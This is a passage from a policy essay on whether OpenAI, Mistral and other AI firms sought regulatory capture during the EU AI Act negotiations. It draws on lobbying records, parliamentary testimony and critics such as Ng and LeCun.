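The three governments said they feared that if a code bound only the major providers, customers would trust smaller European ones less, according to Reuters' account of their paper in The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. A buyer might prefer a model that had passed an official test, but a small provider worried about its reputation could have chosen to meet the stricter standard voluntarily. A regime with no initial sanctions also seems unlikely to have earned much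 trust.

Mistral's ambitions may explain more. The company wanted to compete with Google and Meta, and it announced a $415 million funding round within days of the December deal. A threshold that exempted it in 2023 might cover it two years later. O also objected on principle. He told the inquiry in 2026 that the law should not regulate the computing power used to train a model when the same power might help forecast the weather or recommend cat videos. He would have accepted strong duties for risky applications or for companies with very many users.

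If Mistral, a small company, only wanted an advantage over its rivals, opposing the upper tier was an odd choice. In the short run, the tier would have raised its rivals' costs and left Mistral's nearly unchanged.

### What France and Mistral won and lost

By late November Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with basic information duties for all providers and binding rules for models posing systemic risk. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* lists cybersecurity, evaluation and testing among those rules. The Commission had also drafted a compromise that replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". Negotiators agreed provisional terms for these models early on 7 December and finished the full deal on the night of 8 to 9 December.

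| Issue | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Codes of conduct, with a mandatory model card | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply |
| Tiers | None | Basic duties for all models and a stricter systemic-risk tier |
| Testing | Model cards might report the results of tests | Providers in the upper tier must test their models and reduce systemic risks |
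| Sanctions | None at first | Fines, which the Commission has been able to impose since August 2026 |
| Open-source models | No special treatment | Exempt from some basic duties unless they pose systemic risk |

France lost on nearly every point in the non-paper, but both France and Mistral gained a great deal compared with Parliament's June text, whose Article 28b would have applied the same broad set of duties to every foundation model. Corporate Europe Observatory says that negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, and that GPT-4 was then the only system above the compute threshold. Mistral also benefited from the partial exemption for open-source models. Mensch opposed limits on publishing models and said in TIME's *Mistral AI* that he saw no risk in publishing them, "only benefits".

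Both start-ups seemed content. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis said "a lot of work" had led to improvements "on the finish line".

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with the large technology companies, captured the process. The evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced their own governments is fairly strong, since they had repeated access to senior politicians and the governments adopted arguments very close to theirs. It is less clear how much this changed the law. Negotiators were already discussing a tiered approach in October, before the walkout and the non-paper, so Parliament's retreat from uniform duties was probably under way. The French and German revolt may have weakened the lower tier and certainly gave Parliament a reason to compromise, but the tiered structure survived the governments'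 explicit opposition.

France and Germany also had motives independent of the lobbying. Both wanted a domestic AI industry, and Corporate Europe Observatory itself describes an April 2023 German ministry memo that recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. Both were also elected governments acting openly, so their choice is harder to call capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, even if the lobbying helped to shape it.

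### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, offer Mistral's models to its customers, and give Mistral access to its computing power. Mistral had spent months telling politicians that Europe needed an independent AI industry, so the announcement embarrassed some of its supporters.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the AI Act negotiations. According to him, many participants had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less toward the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The Commission said separately that it would look at the partnership under competition law.

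The timing is suspicious, but Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document or witness showing that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf. Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose the rules. Microsoft's investment was small, less than a twentieth of the round Mistral had announced in December. That round included American investors such as Nvidia, Salesforce and Andreessen Horowitz, so Mistral's independence was already open to question before February.

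The large companies also continued to speak out. On 27 November 2023, several trade associations representing European and international technology companies criticized the proposed rules for general-purpose systems and foundation models in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They too argued that the proposals conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach. Large companies may well have been glad to let a popular French start-up lead the argument, which would have required shared interests but no secret agreement.

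### Mistral since the deal

Mistral has mostly treated the AI Act as a nuisance it can live with. Mensch objected early on to any duty to reveal the company's trade secrets. In March 2025 he said that the law might have been premature and too focused on technology but was "in a workable state" (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). He considered Europe's fragmented market a bigger problem. Later that year Mistral both joined a call to pause the Act and signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A company can prefer a delay and still prepare for the rules, but the call for a pause shows that Mistral did not welcome the Act, even if Mensch found it workable. In a policy playbook for Europe, Mistral AI asks for simpler regulation "without sacrificing values".

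Mensch testified under oath to the same parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence on 12 May 2026, the day before O. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that Mistral had 1,000 employees, five of whom worked on compliance. Mensch said this was doable for Mistral, but that the rules would frighten someone starting a company. The five also deal with data protection and copyright law, so the AI Act accounts for only part of their work. Five people were half a percent of Mistral's staff at the time of the hearing, but would have been nearly a quarter of its staff in December 2023.

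In the same testimony, Mensch said that regulation favors big companies, especially in technology, because only a fairly solid company can absorb the extra cost. He has also accused American competitors of "fear marketing" and of calling for regulation to entrench their monopolies, according to PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' fear marketing on AI regulation*. This is the capture objection, but his evidence in the hearing was about compliance costs, and he gave no example of an American company obtaining a strict European rule that it wanted. He told the inquiry that American companies win in Brussels because they have more lobbyists, who get new rules applied in the most favorable way, which sounds more like corrosive capture. The committee did not ask him about Mistral's own lobbying in 2023.

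O made a similar argument about small companies the next day. He said the rules based on the computing power used in training were no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but new companies would have to spend theirs on lawyers and compliance staff. O could not remember which articles caused the trouble when Chatelain asked him. He also said that developers above the threshold must request an authorization, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission. A new company well below the threshold would not have to notify it.

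O then wondered aloud whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the AI Act. Chatelain replied that people were starting AI companies in France every day. Neither gave figures on how the Act had affected the number or size of those companies.

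## What the two cases share, where they differ, and how each side reads them

OpenAI and Mistral both broadly wanted the AI Act to place the heaviest duties on the companies that apply a model rather than on the company that builds it. The two cases differ in most other respects.

| | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Size in 2023 | Market leader with a billion-dollar Microsoft partnership | 22 employees and a valuation of about $2 billion in December |
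| Public stance on catastrophic risk | Altman warned of it and proposed licences for the most capable models | Mensch saw no risk in publishing models and later accused American rivals of "fear marketing" |
| Request | General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | The law should regulate applications, not models |
| Main route | Commission and Council officials | The French government |
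| Result | No high-risk status by default, but binding duties for model providers, including an upper tier | The same binding duties, lighter than Parliament's version and with a partial open-source exemption |

Only OpenAI publicly asked for regulation, so the charge of saying one thing and requesting another doesn't apply to Mistral. Mensch and O argued in public for roughly what the French government then demanded in the negotiations.

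OpenAI also lobbied Parliament, holding seven meetings with members (MEPs) in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Four took place in March, when Parliament's two lead negotiators were proposing to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they wrote complex text without human oversight. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, recalled that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could for safety and asked for "flexibility". Parliament later dropped the proposal, which resembled the entry that OpenAI had opposed in its White Paper. The timing makes it more plausible that OpenAI influenced that decision, but Google and Microsoft also had four meetings each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven.

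### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made one of the best-known statements of the capture objection in October 2023. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports that he called this fear a weapon for lobbyists who wanted laws that would damage open source. In December he told a US Senate forum that large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. He put the odds of AI causing human extinction within a century at roughly one in 10 million.

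In a post on X in October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

Neither Ng nor LeCun has changed his view. In September 2026 Ng called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry was again stoking them to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Forlini reported in October that LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A month later LeCun accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic insists that it never sought a ban (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

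The accusers have interests too. LeCun worked at Meta when it published the weights of its models, so rules against open models would have hurt his employer. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites him among corporate figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. They may still be right, so it is worth looking at what the companies requested.

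### Do the cases refute the objection?

On the simplest reading, the two cases count against the claim that the leading AI firms want strict rules to keep out competitors. If they did, OpenAI should have asked for strict rules in Brussels, but it asked for lighter ones.

The larger companies did the same. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments during the trilogues. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market. Both companies wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column format. The fourth column, where the agreed text would have gone, contained "Meta's suggestion" for dozens of articles.

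Microsoft and Google disagreed about the proposed upper tier for the most capable models. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported the tier, Microsoft asked lawmakers to cover only the most capable models. A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

Microsoft's request fits the entry-barrier theory especially poorly, because it sought rules that would bind Microsoft and its largest rivals and exempt everyone smaller. By one estimate, about ten providers would have fallen into the upper tier, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft may only have been conceding a point it expected to lose, but a company trying to burden start-ups would have asked for the reverse.

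Some experts doubt that AI companies need regulatory barriers. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about American AI policy in January and February 2024. An economist at a think tank told them that the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. A think-tank executive said that AI developers weren't seeking such barriers yet because they hadn't successfully commercialized their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

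Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of regulation to affect competition. The study has clear limits because Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The answers are the expectations of informed outsiders, most of whom did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

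*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, partly because of the danger of capture. But it concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones that shut out rivals.

A defender of the objection can reply that all the European documents concern a single bill, which the companies did not write and could not stop. A firm in that position will try to soften the bill, whatever rules it would like elsewhere. This reply is fair, and Ng could still argue that the same firms want entry barriers in Washington. But he could no longer use the AI Act as an example, and it was the most important AI law under negotiation when he made the charge.

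### Strict rules later, light rules now

The documents don't rule out a subtler version of the objection, that a firm may welcome future rules or rules it designed itself while resisting rules that bind the products it sells today. One reason, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, is that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little extra and forces competitors to reach the same level.

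OpenAI's conduct fits this well, since Altman wanted licences for more capable models while the company sought relief for GPT-3 in its White Paper. Social Europe charges more broadly that technology companies publicly called for regulation but privately fiercely resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models". This is a slight overstatement, since Microsoft was prepared to accept rules for the most capable models.

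This version is weak because it fits almost any behavior. Requests for strict rules count as attempts to keep out competitors and requests for light rules as self-protection, though a sincere company might make the same requests.

A better test is how a company responds when strict rules for advanced models become a real prospect. If Google really wanted such rules, it failed this test in October 2023. OpenAI's record is mixed, because Altman complained about the AI Act in May 2023 but the company signed the Code of Practice two years later.

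### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule can have both sincere and selfish support in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers profited from them because legal sellers had to close. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. The two groups had to want the same law, but they didn't have to cooperate or like each other.

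The investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast safety campaigners as Baptists and AI executives as bootleggers. (His own firm invested in Mistral six months later.)

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model doesn't fit the European cases. Digital rights groups wanted binding duties for makers of AI models, but the companies wanted fewer, so no coalition formed behind a strict rule. The model comes closer if it is reversed to describe support for lighter rules. Mistral made a sympathetic case for them, based on Europe's technological independence, and the American companies stood to gain from the same rules. But Mistral, unlike Yandle's Baptists, had money at stake.

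The United States in 2026 is a better candidate, because some AI executives and safety campaigners now both ask for binding rules. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei publicly suggested independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI labs and government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and labs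 would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. The European pattern held in part. Anthropic's private draft looks softer than its later public proposals, and OpenAI's limits concern mainly future models. Brockman had also helped to form a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic was privately lobbying for a new federal law, though a fairly weak one, while neither OpenAI nor Mistral had privately lobbied for a new law in Europe.

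### Extinction as a distraction

Several digital rights groups think that corrosive capture did take place and that talk of extinction helped. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, but AI executives, he argues, point to a much larger harm in the future. This makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and makes the executives seem like the only people who can control the technology.

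Kayser-Bril relies mainly on a sequence of events. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter about extinction in May 2023. That September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated its words in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary American rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory also holds that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted from present harms. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, still described the executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection in September 2026.

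The companies had access. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023 (67 percent) were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings, of which 84 (87 percent) were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff.

These counts have limits. The group collected the Parliament data on 12 October 2023, before the hardest part of the trilogues, and could count only meetings that MEPs had registered. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited a lower figure of 77 percent for the Commission, from a later count for 2023. "Industry" also covers companies with opposed interests, since a firm that buys a model may want the model's maker to carry the duties. A meeting count also doesn't show what anyone asked for or whether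 they got it.

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure capture more systematically. They sorted it into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying and the revolving door between government and industry, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI Act trilogues and three international AI summits.

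The list of mechanisms behind that number includes breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but doesn't show that anyone captured a regulator. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the choice of articles greatly affected the results. Two people coded each of the 100 articles and agreed completely on only 21 before discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes.

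Their results are more useful on the question of distraction. The team grouped the arguments that accompanied capture into 11 recurring narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, followed by national interest and competitiveness. Extinction is not on the list. (Some of it may have ended up under a separate mechanism for hyping technology.)

OpenAI and Mistral both made their case without relying on the risk of human extinction. OpenAI's White Paper argued that its systems were safe enough to stay out of the high-risk class, and Mistral dismissed the danger.

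Warnings about advanced AI may have added to the firms' duties. Corporate Europe Observatory recalls that when the ethicist Thomas Metzinger proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence in a Commission expert group, nobody took him seriously. Less than five years later, negotiators were discussing special rules for models that "may not yet be fully understood". Constantin points out that the final Act's description of systemic risks includes loss of human control and models that copy themselves.

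The best support for the distraction theory came later, when the 2026 omnibus postponed the rules on present harms, in areas like hiring and policing, but not the duties on the most capable models. Yet the package's official justification was simplification, which again suggests that firms and officials could weaken rules without talking about extinction.

### What strict rules do to small firms

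Mistral's complaints about compliance costs support one premise of the capture objection, that strict rules hurt small firms, whatever the large firms intended. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the same point against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen report that he called the plan "regulatory capture" and said its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may unwittingly invite capture because they depend on the dominant companies for expertise.

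The premise is plausible, but it doesn't establish the rest of the objection. A rule can help large firms by accident, and under Carpenter and Moss's standard it is capture only if the industry worked to bring it about. The size of the effect also depends on the rule, and the AI Act's upper tier would not have applied to Mistral in 2023.

Sacks's version also depends on whether Amodei's rules would cover small custom models. Those rules or later ones might, because safety advocates worry too about small models that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. Lawmakers who exempt small developers to protect competition would have to accept some of that risk.
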